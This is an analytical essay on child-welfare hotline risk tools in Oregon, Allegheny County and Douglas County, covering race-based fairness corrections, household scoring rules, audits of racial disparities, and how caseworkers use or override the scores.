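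The tool gave each child two scores from 1 to 4. One reflected the chance that the child would be removed within two years if the agency investigated. The other reflected the chance that, if the agency closed the report, a later report about the child would lead to an investigation. The scores used more than 180 items, all from child-welfare records, including the child's race. Eleven screeners began using the tool in December 2018, and by about July 2019 roughly 90% of screeners had been trained and were using it, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*.

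The correction gave each racial group its own cut-offs between scores. An optimiser searched for cut-offs that evened out error rates between groups, kept the model's predictive performance high and stayed close to the original cut-offs. Oregon DHS chose to equalise both false positive and false negative rates, partly because the alternatives it considered covered only one kind of error or neither. It preferred to adjust the scores afterwards because that works with any model and is easy to explain.

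To measure progress, the department compared error rates between every pair of groups. For each kind of error, it divided the smaller rate by the larger. The lowest of all these ratios was the tool's "error rate balance", where 1 means the rates are equal. For the removal score, the correction raised the balance from 0.43 to 0.76, and accuracy fell from 81% to 79%. The report identifies groups only by codes, so the group names below are what the codes probably mean.

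| Group | False positive rate, before | After | False negative rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White or Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

Oregon's fairness correction for race led to more Black children being rated high-risk, not fewer. Black children had the lowest false positive rate before the correction, so evening out the rates meant raising theirs. The correction lowered the false positive rate only for Native American children, who had been wrongly flagged about twice as often as most others.

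The two-point fall in accuracy is a poor measure of the correction's drawbacks. Only 7% of the children in the data entered foster care, so a tool that flagged nobody would have been about 93% accurate. The error rates are more informative, and imply roughly ten additional false flags for every additional child correctly flagged.

In its brief, the department listed the results it expected by December 2019, including less disproportionate placement of children of colour. Equalising error rates does not by itself achieve this, because one group can still get high scores more often than another. The department was also merging its local hotlines into one and hiring about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. It acknowledged that the effect of any single change might be hard to identify.

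### The reunification model

Purdy and Glass developed the method further for a second Oregon tool, which predicted whether a foster child who returned to their parents would be back in care for at least 14 days within a year. This happened in 17% of cases. The tool was meant to help staff return more children home safely and identify returns that needed extra support.

The work group that settled on equal error rates included caseworkers, managers, a tribal representative, and current and former foster youth and foster parents. The published list doesn't mention parents whose children were in care. Purdy and Glass argue for equalising both error rates on the grounds that going home is right for some children and wrong for others, whereas everyone who applies for a loan wants it.

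Their procedure looks for the group cut-offs that minimise

(1 − *w*) × (1 − *E*) + *w* × Δ

*E* is the error rate balance, Δ is the share of children whose score changes, and *w* is the weight given to staying close to the original scores. Purdy and Glass tried 101 values of *w* between 0 and 1. They chose the fairest cut-offs because even those changed fewer than 5% of scores. An older method can equalise error rates exactly by assigning some scores at random, but Oregon's stakeholders would not accept that.

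The middle cut-off separates below-average from above-average risk. Originally, a predicted risk of 12.8% counted as high for every group. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published error rates and failure rates.

| Group | Corrected cut-off | False positive rate, before | After | Flagged returns that failed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.6% | 34.0% | 29.4% | 33% | 35% |
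| Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian | 11.0% | 20.6% | 25.2% | 33% | 31% |
| Native American | 13.5% | 31.0% | 28.7% | 35% | 36% |
| White | 12.4% | 27.9% | 28.7% | 31% | 31% |

In Purdy and Glass's study, the correction favoured Black children, but it also meant that a flag no longer had the same meaning for the two groups. Overall accuracy at this cut-off fell only from 71% to 70%, although they warn that their results may be optimistic because they chose and tested the cut-offs on the same data.

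The uncorrected model was not well calibrated either. At the lowest score, one group's failure rate was about half of another's. When they ran the procedure again with calibration as the goal, it improved calibration at all four score levels and changed 5.6% of scores. So someone still has to choose which kind of fairness the software should be used to pursue.

### Why Oregon dropped the tool

In May 2022 the department emailed staff that the hotline would stop using the algorithm at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) reported the decision for the Associated Press in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, a few weeks after the AP published its review of the Allegheny tool. In the email, the department cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in which families it investigates. The Structured Decision Making checklist replaced the algorithm.

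The department's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, gave Ho and Burke a more procedural reason, saying the algorithm would "no longer be necessary" because it could not be used with the new screening process. He said officials had long been considering a change, but he would not explain further or discuss any disparities behind the decision. Ron Wyden, a US senator from Oregon who had questioned the department about racial bias after the Allegheny story, welcomed the move.

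Sunderland also told Willamette Week (2022) that the department had built in the correction because it knew algorithms could perpetuate racial bias. The public explanations do not make clear whether the correction had failed, screeners had ignored the scores, or the department preferred another system. Oregon's experience is therefore weak evidence against race-based corrections, though it does show that having one was not enough to keep the tool in use.

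According to Sunderland, the department had paused the reunification tool's pilot months earlier because of inadequate data and did not expect to resume it soon.

### Whether a correction should use race

Under the corrected reunification cut-offs, a Black child with a 14% predicted risk of a failed return would score 2, and a Hispanic child with a 12% risk would score 3. The Hispanic child would get the worse score despite having the lower predicted risk. Many people would call that unfair, regardless of the effect on group averages. Explicit racial cut-offs also raise legal questions.

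Purdy and Glass reply that methods which formally treat groups the same still treat them differently, through hidden changes to the model, and do it less effectively. Suppose a builder lowers group B's scores by giving less weight to living in a poor neighbourhood. Group A families in those neighbourhoods will also get lower scores, while the scores of group B families elsewhere won't change. Separate cut-offs are more precise, and outsiders can see exactly what the agency has done. Purdy and Glass add that the different treatment serves equity, one of the department's stated values.

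The builder of a risk tool can use race to predict risk, to set constraints during training, or to choose a cut-off when a family is reported. Oregon used it for prediction and for cut-offs. A county could use race only during training, so that screeners and software never need it for a new referral. However, this brings back the hidden adjustments that Purdy and Glass criticise.

Transparency about the cut-offs could undo the correction, because workers who know that the cut-offs differ by race may adjust for race themselves, as they might with any uncalibrated score. Purdy and Glass acknowledge this and say that training has to address it. That would be difficult, particularly at a hotline where most of the staff are new.

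### Equal errors on a biased outcome

All of these corrections treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Nico'Lee Biddle, a former foster child who worked in Allegheny County's system as a therapist, argues that even a perfect tool would not help, because "it's designed from very imperfect data systems". A correction based on biased records can also make a good tool worse.

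In the earlier example of equal harm and unequal removals, the agency removes 60 of the 100 harmed children in each group, plus 18 unharmed children in group A and 54 in group B. Measured against removals, a tool that flags exactly the harmed children would miss 18 of the 78 removed children in group A (23%) and 54 of the 114 in group B (47%). It would fail the test for equal false negative rates, even though it made no mistakes about harm.

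To bring group B's rate down to 23%, the agency would have to lower that group's cut-off until the tool correctly predicted about 28 more removals. All 28 would be removals of unharmed children whom the agency should have left at home.

Before Oregon's correction, Black children had the highest false negative rate of any group, 36%, so the correction flagged more of them. This was an improvement if the tool had been missing Black children in danger, but if caseworkers had been removing Black children too readily, it made the tool's flags match those decisions more closely. An agency cannot tell which was the case from removal records, so it needs outside evidence to know whether to flag more children in a group or fewer.

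## Turning scores into screening rules

A risk model gives each child a probability, but hotline staff have to make one decision about a whole household. Allegheny County gets from the probabilities to a decision through rules for grouping the probabilities, setting cut-offs, handling siblings, choosing which scores trigger a default, and determining what the screener sees. The developers compared accuracy by race one child at a time, so their comparison leaves out most of these rules. A tool can be equally accurate for Black and White children on that comparison and still flag Black families much more often.

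The fullest outside test of the rules is *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the ACLU and the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG).

### Grouping probabilities into scores

The developers ranked child records by predicted probability of removal and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups. A probability in the top 5% gets a score of 20, one in the next 5% gets 19, and so on down to 1. Chouldechova and colleagues called the choice of 20 groups "not a principled decision".

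A score is a rank, but a screener could easily mistake it for a probability and read 20 out of 20 as near-certain removal. In the second version's test data, around 55% of the records that scored 20 led to removal within two years, according to the methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

Risk also rises unevenly with the score. The methodology report for the first version, reprinted in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), sorts referrals into four risk classes of roughly similar size. The removal rates within two years, from the lowest class to the highest, are 1.8%, 4.4%, 8.9% and 22.3%, so most of the difference in risk is between the top two classes.

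The ranking also depends on old data. The ACLU auditors point out that in 2021 the county was still scoring new referrals against referrals from 2010 to 2014. If the county's records on families have become more detailed since then, more than 5% of newly referred children could score 20. More families would then meet the high-risk default even if the cut-offs stayed the same.

### Where to put the cut-off

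For the first version, the county wanted a cut-off that would catch as many as possible of the children involved in deaths and near-deaths that the state requires it to review. The resulting "mandatory screen-in" class covered 24% of referrals and 60 of the 123 cases linked to such an event. The event happened more than 50 days after the referral in only 18 of the 123 cases, so an investigation could have prevented few of them. The developers say they used these cases as a sign of a high-risk family, which is reasonable, but the cut-off is based on a small number of cases and still misses about half of them.

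The same report gives the racial make-up of each class, so we can calculate how often the cut-off flagged each group. Black children made up 37.1% of the records and 51.4% of the mandatory class. The flag rate was therefore 0.24 × 0.514 / 0.371, or 33%, for Black children and 0.24 × 0.486 / 0.629, or 19%, for other children.

Suppose the county had extended the default to the next class down. It would have caught about four-fifths of removals instead of just over half, and flagged 63% of Black children and 44% of the others. The gap would have grown from 15 percentage points to 19, while the ratio between the two rates fell from 1.8 to 1.4. Someone who measured disparity as a difference would say the lower cut-off was worse, and someone who measured it as a ratio would say it was better. (The next class also depended on predicted re-referrals, so the calculation is rough.)

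### One score for the whole household

The screener sees only the highest score of any child in the home. Suppose each child has a 10% chance of passing the cut-off. A family with one child then has a 10% chance of a flag. With three children, the chance that none of them passes is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of a flag. In general, if *q* is the chance for each child and *n* the number of children, the household's chance is

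1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

This assumes that siblings' scores are independent, but they are not, because siblings usually share parents, a home and much of the family's record. If siblings always had identical scores, the chance would stay at 10% however many there were, so the real figure lies between 10% and the figure for independent scores.

According to the county's figures, scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records by design, but the high-risk protocol covered 24% of referrals when the second version was introduced. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' data, neglect referrals list an average of 2.27 children. If siblings' scores were independent, about 30% of referrals would include at least one child with a score of 18 or above. The correlation between siblings' scores therefore seems to offset less than half of the increase that comes from counting referrals instead of children.

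Rittenhouse and colleagues also note that referrals involving Black children tend to list more children, so the household rule can produce racial differences in flag rates even if the model does not. Suppose every child in two groups has the same 10% chance of passing the cut-off. Half of group A's referrals list one child and half list two, while half of group B's list two and half list three. If siblings' scores were independent, the hotline would flag 14.5% of group A's referrals and 23% of group B's, but an audit that counted children would find identical flag rates.

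There is still a good argument for the rule. An investigator visits a home, and the chance that at least one child there is in danger can't be lower than the chance for the child at greatest risk. Averaging the children's scores could obscure the danger to one child if two siblings were safe. Also, even before the county had a tool, it required staff to assess every child on a referral.

The probabilities are estimates. If they were exact, the argument would be decisive, but the highest of several estimates is more likely than the others to be too high. Each additional child adds another estimate that could be too high. A county could check for this by comparing how often a child is removed from flagged families of different sizes. If removals were less common among flagged families with three children than among those with one, the rule would be overstating the risk in larger families.

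The developers tested the second version on whole referrals and found that between 43% and 48% of those it flagged had at least one child removed within two years (the report's text and table disagree). They give this figure only for all families together, and their comparisons by race count children rather than referrals.

### Defaults and display

The high-risk protocol covered 24% of referrals and the original low-risk protocol covered 4%, so the defaults at first steered six times as many referrals towards an investigation as away from one. The low-risk rule was widened in 2019, but it is still harder for larger families to meet. About 60% of child records score 12 or below. If siblings' scores were independent, only 22% of families with three children would have all three in that range. A single child under 7 also rules a family out, whatever the scores are. Black children's referrals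 tend to list more children overall and more young children.

Different children can meet the score and age conditions of the high-risk protocol. For example, a 17-year-old who scores 18 and a toddler who scores 2 together meet both. The county's methodology report is inconsistent about the age limit. Its definition includes 16-year-olds, but the notice shown to screeners refers to children under 16.

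In its 2019 answers to common questions, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains that it worried about the score having too much power, so it chose defaults that supervisors can override. The defaults still give the score some power, because a supervisor has to justify in writing a decision to screen out a high-risk referral but not a decision to screen it in.

The display has changed too. Screeners using the first version saw a number on a drawing of a thermometer, along with a risk class. In an early survey, 44% of them found the thermometer at least somewhat helpful, and 19% found it of little or no help. The second version has a bar that runs from green to red, and a notice replaces the number when a protocol applies. Hiding the number may stop staff from treating a 20 as proof, but it also stops them from seeing whether a family only just reached 18.

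Neither display shows which child the score belongs to. The ACLU auditors illustrate this with an invented family whose children are 5, 10 and 15 years old and have scores of 5, 10 and 18, respectively. The call is about the youngest. The county could show the screener all three scores, only the alleged victim's score of 5, or the highest score. Under its actual rules, the screener sees a high-risk notice with no indication that it comes from the teenager's score.

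### How the audit tested the scoring rules

The county gave the auditors anonymised referral records from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 items for each child. The developers had used nearly the same data to build the second version of the model. The county also supplied the weights for several versions and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors mostly analysed the model in use in July 2021, which they call version 2.1. They applied the county's later, wider protocols to the older records to see whom the rules would have flagged.

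When every child kept an individual score, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates, with differences only at 1 and 20. When each household received a single score, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black households. Under the protocols, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households would have been classified as high-risk. The developers' figures for the first version, which the county had held since 2017, imply similar rates.

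The number of children does not explain the whole gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children. The auditors' definition of a Black household may also contribute to the gap. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person on the referral as Black, and a referral that names more people is more likely to meet that test. But this could not easily produce a gap of 13 points.

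The auditors then defined six "policies" by combining different ways of reporting scores with two ways of measuring the outcome, removal of the particular child or removal of any child in the home. The tool often looked best when they measured it child by child, as the developers had. When they measured it in ways closer to its actual use, it sometimes had a lower AUC (a measure of how well it ranks children), a higher false positive rate and larger racial differences.

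They also calculated a cross-group AUC, which compares removed children from one racial group with children from the other group who stayed at home. Calculating an ordinary AUC for each race leaves out that comparison, which matters because a hotline ranks all families on one scale. The cross-group AUC was significantly worse for Black people under all six policies.

The auditors do not recommend any of the alternatives or try to settle whether the tool is fair. Using only the alleged victim's score would remove the effect of family size, but it could miss a sibling in greater danger, and the developers call the labelling of victims "somewhat arbitrary". Showing every child's score looks more promising. The county could keep its default whenever any child scores 18 or above, and the supervisor would at least know which child had triggered it.

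### Records a family can never shed

The audit also tested the items that feed the score. Some of these record whether a person has *ever* been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. The second version's published list includes one for whether a parent has been on juvenile probation, so a mother whose case ended at 16 still carries the marker at 35. The auditors found that markers of this kind were much more common in Black households:

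| At least one person on the referral has ever been | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

These markers interact with the household rule. Each additional person on a referral makes it more likely that someone has a record, and each additional child adds another score that the record could push past the cut-off. Among referrals that named five or more people, the high-risk protocol would have covered 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households.

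The auditors refitted the model without the records to find out what they contributed. Removing every "ever" item lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737, and the gap among those larger referrals fell from 17.4 points to 15.6. Removing the juvenile probation data had the same small effect on the AUC, and the share of families with a probation record whom the tool labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%.

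They looked at disability through the county's records of publicly funded behavioural health services. Among people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used these services, scores were up to 3 points higher when the alleged perpetrator had used them, enough to move a child from 15 to 18 and into the high-risk protocol. Refitting the model without the behavioural health data changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

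The developers' margin of error for the AUC was about 0.012 in either direction, so a loss of 0.002 is negligible by the standard they used to choose the model. But the AUC covers the whole ranking, and the default depends only on the top of it, so the refitted model might still catch fewer removals at the cut-off. Deleting every permanent marker closes only about a tenth of the gap among larger referrals, presumably because other items carry much of the same information.

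### The replies

The auditors asked the county for comments in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. ABC 17 News reported that a county spokesman did not answer reporters' detailed questions that March about critiques of the tool's data, including the ACLU's.

The county had defended the disability-related items before the audit came out, saying that they can help predict whether a child will be removed and that it knew of no concerns about them from past evaluations or community feedback (Fortune, 2023). That is a weak defence if the model predicts almost as well without them.

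In its 2019 answers, the county says that no family's score is permanent, because scores change with the underlying data. This is true of items such as the number of referrals in the past year, but a marker that records whether something has "ever" happened does not expire. The county also says that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits went with a *lower* score. The tool's second version dropped the benefits data, so this no longer helps those families.

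More broadly, the county responds by pointing to results. In a 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services argues that perceived effects often differ from actual ones and that some concerns may be unfounded. It had already published a summary of an outside evaluation, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), which reports narrower racial gaps after the county adopted the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom developed the tool, likewise think it should be compared with screeners working without it. They dismiss another group's simulation as "purely theoretical" because it left out the people who make the decisions.

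The ACLU audit is open to the same objection. In their public summary, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues say they wrote "could have" because they modelled scores for referrals made before the tool existed. Their 13-point gap is not much larger than the 11-point gap in actual screening decisions before 2016, so it does not show that the tool widened the gap. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* claims too much in its title and wrongly lists race among the tool's inputs.

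But the county and the auditors are mostly answering different questions. An evaluation can show whether families are doing better than they did in 2015, but not whether they would do better still if the county reported each child's score or dropped the probation records, because the county has not tried either.

By the time the audit appeared, the county had replaced the model with one that the auditors call version 3, which they lacked the data to test. According to the ACLU, the new version again uses mental health diagnoses, most of which the second version had dropped. To the auditors' knowledge, the protocols stayed the same. Rittenhouse and colleagues, however, give the number 3 to a model that went live in July 2019, which is probably the one the auditors tested. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services still describes the tool as in use, and in Rittenhouse and colleagues'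 2026 account, the screener still sees only the highest score in the household.

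## Deciding how workers use the score

Screeners and supervisors might narrow the racial gaps in Allegheny County's scores by noticing the model's errors, or widen them, for instance by discounting a high score more readily when a family is White.

Workers can misuse a score by following its recommendation despite contrary evidence, which researchers call automation bias, or by disregarding the tool after seeing it make mistakes, which they call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on Kentucky's bail courts as a warning about discretion. Judges there overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black, and the racial gap in jailing grew after the courts adopted the ratings.

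### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County's tool created an accidental test of screeners' judgement. In the tool's first years, some database queries returned zero when a family did have a record, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. The county confirmed to the Associated Press that this went on for more than two years. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown, using data up to December 2017. Their sample has 11,802 referrals in which staff had a choice. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

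Screeners apparently picked up real needs that the wrong scores did not reflect. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who never see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

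Staff were less good at correcting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they treated inflated scores much like accurate ones. When the screen showed the high-risk notice by mistake, they investigated 57% of referrals, compared with 66% of all referrals that showed it. Some of those families probably had correct scores just under the cut-off, so many of the investigations may have been reasonable. Even so, the safeguard seems to have worked better for children the tool underrated than for families it overrated.

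Screeners could have produced much the same results without spotting any errors, by ignoring the score and reading the family's records. In fact, among referrals that deserved the high-risk notice, the investigation rate hardly varied with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that investigations of such referrals rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced. If the display caused the rise, it should not have appeared among families with a wrongly low score. Large errors were uncommon, so the findings may conflict only because there were few such cases.

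Unlike the Kentucky judges, Allegheny's staff did not seem to treat the tool's advice differently by race. Investigations of the highest-risk referrals rose for both Black and White children, slightly more for White children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped screeners catch errors. Screeners could still open the original records, which showed the history missing from the model's inputs because of the fault, and they had learned the job without a score. The second condition will hold for fewer screeners over time, since anyone hired after August 2016 has always had the tool. A county that wants staff to catch errors may first have to train new screeners on referrals without scores.

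### Workers compared with the tool alone

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, simulated using the score alone to decide which cases to investigate. Cases scoring 15 or more would be investigated and the rest closed. They chose 15 because the display's high-risk band started there and the resulting investigation rate was close to the real one. They compared the results with staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018.

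The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses, and sent them a new file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on 35,697 child records.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, first analysis | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 points |
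| Workers with the tool, first analysis | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In both versions, the tool alone produces more than twice the gap that workers did. (Before the county had a tool, the gap was 7.8 points on the corrected data, so workers mostly kept the tool from widening it.)

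Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that the simulation was a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff use the tool, and that the county would never let the tool decide alone. According to Marketplace's *Should an algorithm play a role in child welfare decisions*, the county also said the tool was only meant to "complement and augment" staff decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismissed the simulation for the same reason.

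They are right that the simulation does not show any harm the tool has done. The corrected data also make the comparison between the tool and workers less even. Following the tool at a cut-off of 15 would have led to investigations of about 59% of the Black and White children in the sample, while workers investigated about 47%. That higher rate could explain some of the difference between the racial gap under the tool and the gap under workers' decisions. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the high-risk notice alone covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of White children, a gap of nearly 12 points, even though it applied to only about a quarter of all children.

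A smaller gap also doesn't prove that workers judged better. Suppose screeners had followed the tool in a randomly chosen 40% of cases and decided the rest at random. The random decisions would treat both groups alike, so the tool's 17.9-point gap would shrink to 0.4 × 17.9, or 7.2 points, almost exactly the workers' gap. Accuracy figures can't rule this out. In the first analysis, the tool's decisions matched later removals and repeat referrals more often than the workers' did, by 51.0% to 46.5%. On the corrected data, the workers' decisions matched more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which is more accurate. Screeners' responses to the faulty scores are better evidence that they were not just adding noise, because their disagreements with the displayed scores were associated with families' later need for services.

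The simulation still shows what could happen if staff had less discretion. If the county replaced a random half of the workers' decisions with the tool's, the racial gap would grow from 7.1 points to 12.5. The gap could also grow without anyone deciding to automate the hotline, for example if heavier workloads led staff to accept more scores without checking them. The high-risk protocol already limits discretion. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services even stated on an older web page that allegations at that level "must be investigated", although in Cheng and colleagues' first analysis, supervisors overrode the rule for 21% of the children it covered. If a manager treated those overrides as errors and tried to reduce them, the gap would probably grow.

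### What screeners know and the model does not

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why workers disagreed with the tool. Staff said it gives too little weight to the current allegation and too much to a family's past contact with public services.

In two observed cases, screeners relied on facts that the score could not reflect. In the first, the tool gave a score of 20 to a family with several earlier referrals and more than 50 uses of public behavioural health services. The screener saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody. In the second, the low-risk protocol applied to a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The screener wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

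Five screeners said they also considered race, to allow for biased reporting, and one of them dismissed many reports about Black families as "bogus". Other staff said they did not look at race. Discounting a prejudiced complaint may correct an injustice, but discounting too much could leave a Black child in danger. Someone reading the file later could not easily tell which had happened.

These explanations may not account for the figures. The researchers asked about decisions from 2016 to 2018, when an earlier version of the tool was in use, and showed staff the racial statistics before asking for their views. One supervisor said that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

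*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a companion study by many of the same researchers, examines what makes workers rely on the score. It also draws on observations and interviews with workers. Reliance depended on what workers knew about a case beyond the model's data, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, and pressure from the organisation. Screeners had been told little about how the tool worked and thought it unreliable because it sometimes behaved unexpectedly. They played a game of guessing the score together, partly to learn how the tool worked.

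Kawakami and colleagues also found that workers knew their aim differed from the model's. A screener must judge both whether a child is safe now and what may happen later, while the model predicts removal over two years. A chaotic home can make removal likely at some point without putting the child in danger this week. A worker and the model can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Stapleton and colleagues compare grading workers on the model's target to scoring players at a game they are "not actually playing".

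### Recorded discussions in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of caseworkers discussing live referrals in Douglas County, Colorado, rather than interviews, which depend on what workers remember and are willing to say. Teams review a family's history and the new report, reach a provisional decision, and only then open the score. The county randomly assigned teams to work with or without the score. The transcripts cover 207 referrals from 41 meetings, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral.

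When the score matched the team's view, the discussion ended. One caseworker said, "If your decision is supported, you're good." The researchers found no instance of anyone questioning such a score.

Teams had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, but the teams discussed only the score. Their indifference was partly reasonable, because children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years, and the predicted rates changed only moderately across the middle of the scale.

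When a score contradicted their decision, the teams looked for a fault in the tool instead of reconsidering. They usually said that it relied too much on history, gave too much weight to a factor such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of these criticisms were sound. For example, one team was reviewing a report about a step-parent and thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. But teams also expected the score to reflect parents' criminal records, which this tool did not use. Training lasted three hours, and some staff admitted they had not read the materials.

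Only two decisions changed because of high scores, of 16 and 20, and both changed towards investigation. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the result is imprecise because there were so few referrals. Within the margin of error, the odds of an investigation could be about 1.8 times as high for a family scoring 10 points more. The study took place soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew they were being recorded.

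Allegheny's screeners responded more to their tool than Douglas's teams did. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* treats the closer match between decisions and scores as a sign that staff use the tool effectively. The match shows that the tool influences decisions, but that is good only if the scores justify it. Allegheny also has defaults that take effort to override, while Douglas told its teams that the score did not require any particular action. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found small effects that weakened over time in another western county, where screening teams could see scores only in morning sessions.

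### Who does the extra work

Correcting a tool takes time that agencies seldom set aside. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and enter it into several algorithms. When the results were unreliable or disrupted the agency's procedures, caseworkers had to fix the problems without extra time or resources. Saxena and Guha call this "repair work". They count damage to an agency's decision-making as a harm separate from any wrong decision about a family.

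Screeners don't have to type information into the Allegheny tool, but Saxena and Guha find it ironic that the tool was meant to correct screeners' biases and now relies on screeners to correct its own. During the software fault, staff also compensated for errors that they couldn't see on the display.

Blame can shift to workers too. The county says staff are ultimately responsible for each decision. If a supervisor closes a high-risk referral and the child is later hurt, the written reason in the file will show that a named person overrode a warning. Accepting a needless investigation leaves no such record. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision to close a referral "because of the score". Although staff answer for these decisions, Bruce Noel, who oversees Allegheny's screeners, told the Associated Press that his team had not had much input into the tool's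 development.

Saxena and Guha describe a simple tool, built around caseworkers' own decisions and an understanding of trauma, that led to better outcomes for families. The agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

### Display, reasons and checks

When workers see the score matters more than how it is displayed. If staff see it first, it may influence how they interpret the allegation. Allegheny's screeners make a recommendation before they run the tool, as Douglas County's teams do, but the supervisor who makes the final decision receives the report with the score already attached. Allegheny could have supervisors record a provisional view before they see the score, too. This would take little time and would show how often the score changes their minds.

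The display should list what the score leaves out, beginning with the current allegation. For mid-range scores, it could give the removal rate in words, such as "about 5 in 100 similar children", although Douglas County's experience suggests that staff will ignore a percentage unless their training covers it. Low scores are worth showing because, in the trial reported in *Better Together?*, they may have reduced investigations of Black children by leading workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

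It is harder to decide whether to list the records behind a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list might have helped screeners notice the software fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records, which had the correct information. Linking each item to its source would reduce that risk.

Allegheny's supervisors have to explain a decision to close a high-risk referral but not a decision to investigate one, which makes investigating the easier choice. This may be one reason staff corrected inflated scores less well than scores that were too low, though fear of missing a child in danger could have the same effect. The county could require a reason for either decision on a high-risk referral, and whenever a screener departs from the low-risk default. One line would be enough if it named a fact missing from the score, such as that an investigator looked into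 the same complaint last month. Requiring a reason for mid-range scores would add work for little benefit, because those scores don't clearly favor either decision.

An agency cannot judge its staff by how often they agree with the tool. Suppose two screeners each handle 100 referrals, and the tool's advice is wrong for 20 of each screener's referrals. Each screener overrides the tool 20 times, so both agree with it 80% of the time. The first overrides 15 of the wrong recommendations and 5 of the right ones, and so decides 90 cases correctly. The second overrides 4 wrong ones and 16 right ones, and decides 68 correctly.

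More useful checks look at when staff agree:

| What to compare | Sign of blind agreement | Sign of habitual dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional and final decisions | Staff nearly always switch to match an extreme score | Staff almost never switch |
| Displayed scores and scores recalculated later | Decisions follow the displayed score even when it was wrong | Decisions are the same whatever the screen showed |
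| Families just above and just below a cut-off | Staff investigate nearly everyone above it and far fewer below | The cut-off makes no difference |
| Written reasons | Reasons for agreeing only restate the score | The same stock objection appears in unrelated cases |

A county can run the second check without another software fault. Scores also change when staff correct a record or learn that someone else was the alleged perpetrator, so the county can regularly recalculate past scores and study the referrals whose scores changed. Deliberately showing workers false scores on real referrals would be unethical, but trainers can use false scores on invented referrals, though workers may behave differently when no child is at risk.

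None of the four signs is proof on its own. A screener who never changes a decision may be stubborn, or may have read the records well enough to need no help. To tell the difference, the agency has to follow up the overrides to see how many closed referrals led to a serious new report and how many investigations found a family that needed services. It should compare the results for Black and White families, since a normal overall override rate could hide the pattern found among Kentucky's judges.

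## Measuring what changed after the tool was introduced

A hotline tool can pass every fairness test on its scores and still lead to unfair decisions, because screeners may follow it for some families and ignore it for others. A tool that fails those tests can also make screening fairer if the decisions it replaced were worse. Suppose screeners working alone investigate Black families at a rate 20 percentage points higher than White families, the tool alone would produce a 13-point gap, and screeners using the tool produce a 10-point gap. An audit of the scores would find the 13-point gap but miss that the gap in actual decisions fell from 20 points to 10.

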